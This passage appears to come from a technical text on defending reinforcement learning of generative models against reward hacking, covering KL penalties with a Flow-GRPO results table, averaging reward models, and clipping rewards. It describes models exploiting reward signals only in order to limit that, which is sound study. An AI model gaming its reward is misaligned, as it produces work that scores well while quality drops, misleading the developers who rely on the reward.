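A penalty for leaving the original model has a clear measured effect in image generation. Zhu and colleagues list results for Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The task score is what training rewarded. ImageReward, the separate estimate of human preference, was 0.87 before training:

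| Task | Task score without penalty | Task score with penalty | ImageReward without penalty | ImageReward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and their arrangement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Legible text | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

The penalty barely reduced task performance and prevented a large loss of quality. Early stopping might have done the same, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but a developer would have to know when to stop. Strong penalties also slow training. In their own method, Zhu and colleagues lessen this slowdown by multiplying the penalty by each image's reward, so it is weak for images that still need to improve and strong for those that already score well. This sped up training with little loss of quality.

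Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent, equally large errors makes the typical error about 2.2 times smaller than that of one model. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the models share, so the choice of weights matters. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines reward models by multiplying powers of their probabilities and calibrates the exponents to resist reward hacking. The paper reports better robustness with no loss of alignment performance. Its method reweights responses when the model is in use and does not train the policy.

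Bounding the rewards is the simplest protection against extreme scores. If a developer clips the centred rewards to the range $[-c, c]$, no update can multiply the odds between two candidates by more than $e^{2\kappa c}$, or 7.4 for $\kappa = c = 1$. The bound applies to each update separately, so a small bias can still accumulate over many updates. Clipping also discards the differences in reward between responses that score above the limit.
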